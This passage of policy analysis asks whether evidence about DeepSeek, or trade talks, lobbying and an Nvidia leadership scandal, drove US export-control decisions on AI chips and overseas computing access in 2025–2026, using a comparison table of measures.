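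A scandal helps explain when the rule was announced. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in Joe Biden's White House, said the controversy had driven the rule. It can't have been the only cause, because The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that officials were already drafting the rule by late August. The Information's later story, *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, suggested that publishing the rule could help the department answer its critics. BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

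### Did evidence drive the changes?

If evidence drove a decision, we would expect that evidence to have emerged shortly before the decision and to support it.

| Measure | Did its authors cite DeepSeek? | Reading it embodies | Evidence at the time | Main competing cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App bans and device bill, early 2025 | Yes | None; data security | DeepSeek stored users' data in China; public for weeks | General suspicion of Chinese apps |
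| H20 licence, April 2025 | Not officially | Necessity | R1 made fast memory more valuable; public for under three months | Tariff war with China |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | No | Close to failure | Nothing new that favoured sales to DeepSeek | Rare earths; Nvidia's lobbying |
| Blacklisting approved in 2025, then held back | Yes, as a target | Necessity for the approval; none for the delay | Allegations of military links and shell companies | Trade truce, for the delay |
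| H200 approval, December 2025 | No | Close to failure | DeepSeek said it lacked training compute; public for a week | Trade truce; Nvidia's lobbying |
| Distillation campaign, April 2026 | Yes | Distillation | Detailed company reports; public for two months | Lobbying by American AI companies |
| Overseas computing rule, November 2026 | No | Necessity | Large-scale renting abroad; public for 22 months | Nvidia scandal |

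The H20 comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same administration restricted the chip and then reversed its decision three months later, when what it knew about DeepSeek had hardly changed. Lutnick attributed the reversal to rare earths. China had hurt American manufacturers by limiting rare earth exports, and Washington gave up the chip restriction as part of the settlement. The best defence of the reversal is that officials had learned something about Huawei, which unveiled a powerful new computing system in April 2025, but most of that information was public within days of the licence requirement.

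Trump has more or less confirmed that trade also influenced enforcement. On 16 November 2026 he suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). He was not talking about DeepSeek, but the same department had held back DeepSeek's listing, and his remark makes the anonymous accounts of that delay more believable.

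But Washington sometimes acted despite the risk of upsetting Beijing. It issued the overseas computing rule on the day Trump left for a trip that included talks with Xi, and China's Foreign Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries.

Nvidia's influence is harder to separate from that of the trade talks, because both were reasons to allow sales in July and December 2025. In November 2026 the talks were still a reason not to tighten the rules, but the scandal had weakened Nvidia, and the government tightened them. That suggests lobbying had mattered too, although the scandal also embarrassed Commerce, which needed to show that it was enforcing its controls. A week after the rules were tightened, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after Trump intervened, and within hours Commerce announced that it was blacklisting Megaspeed.
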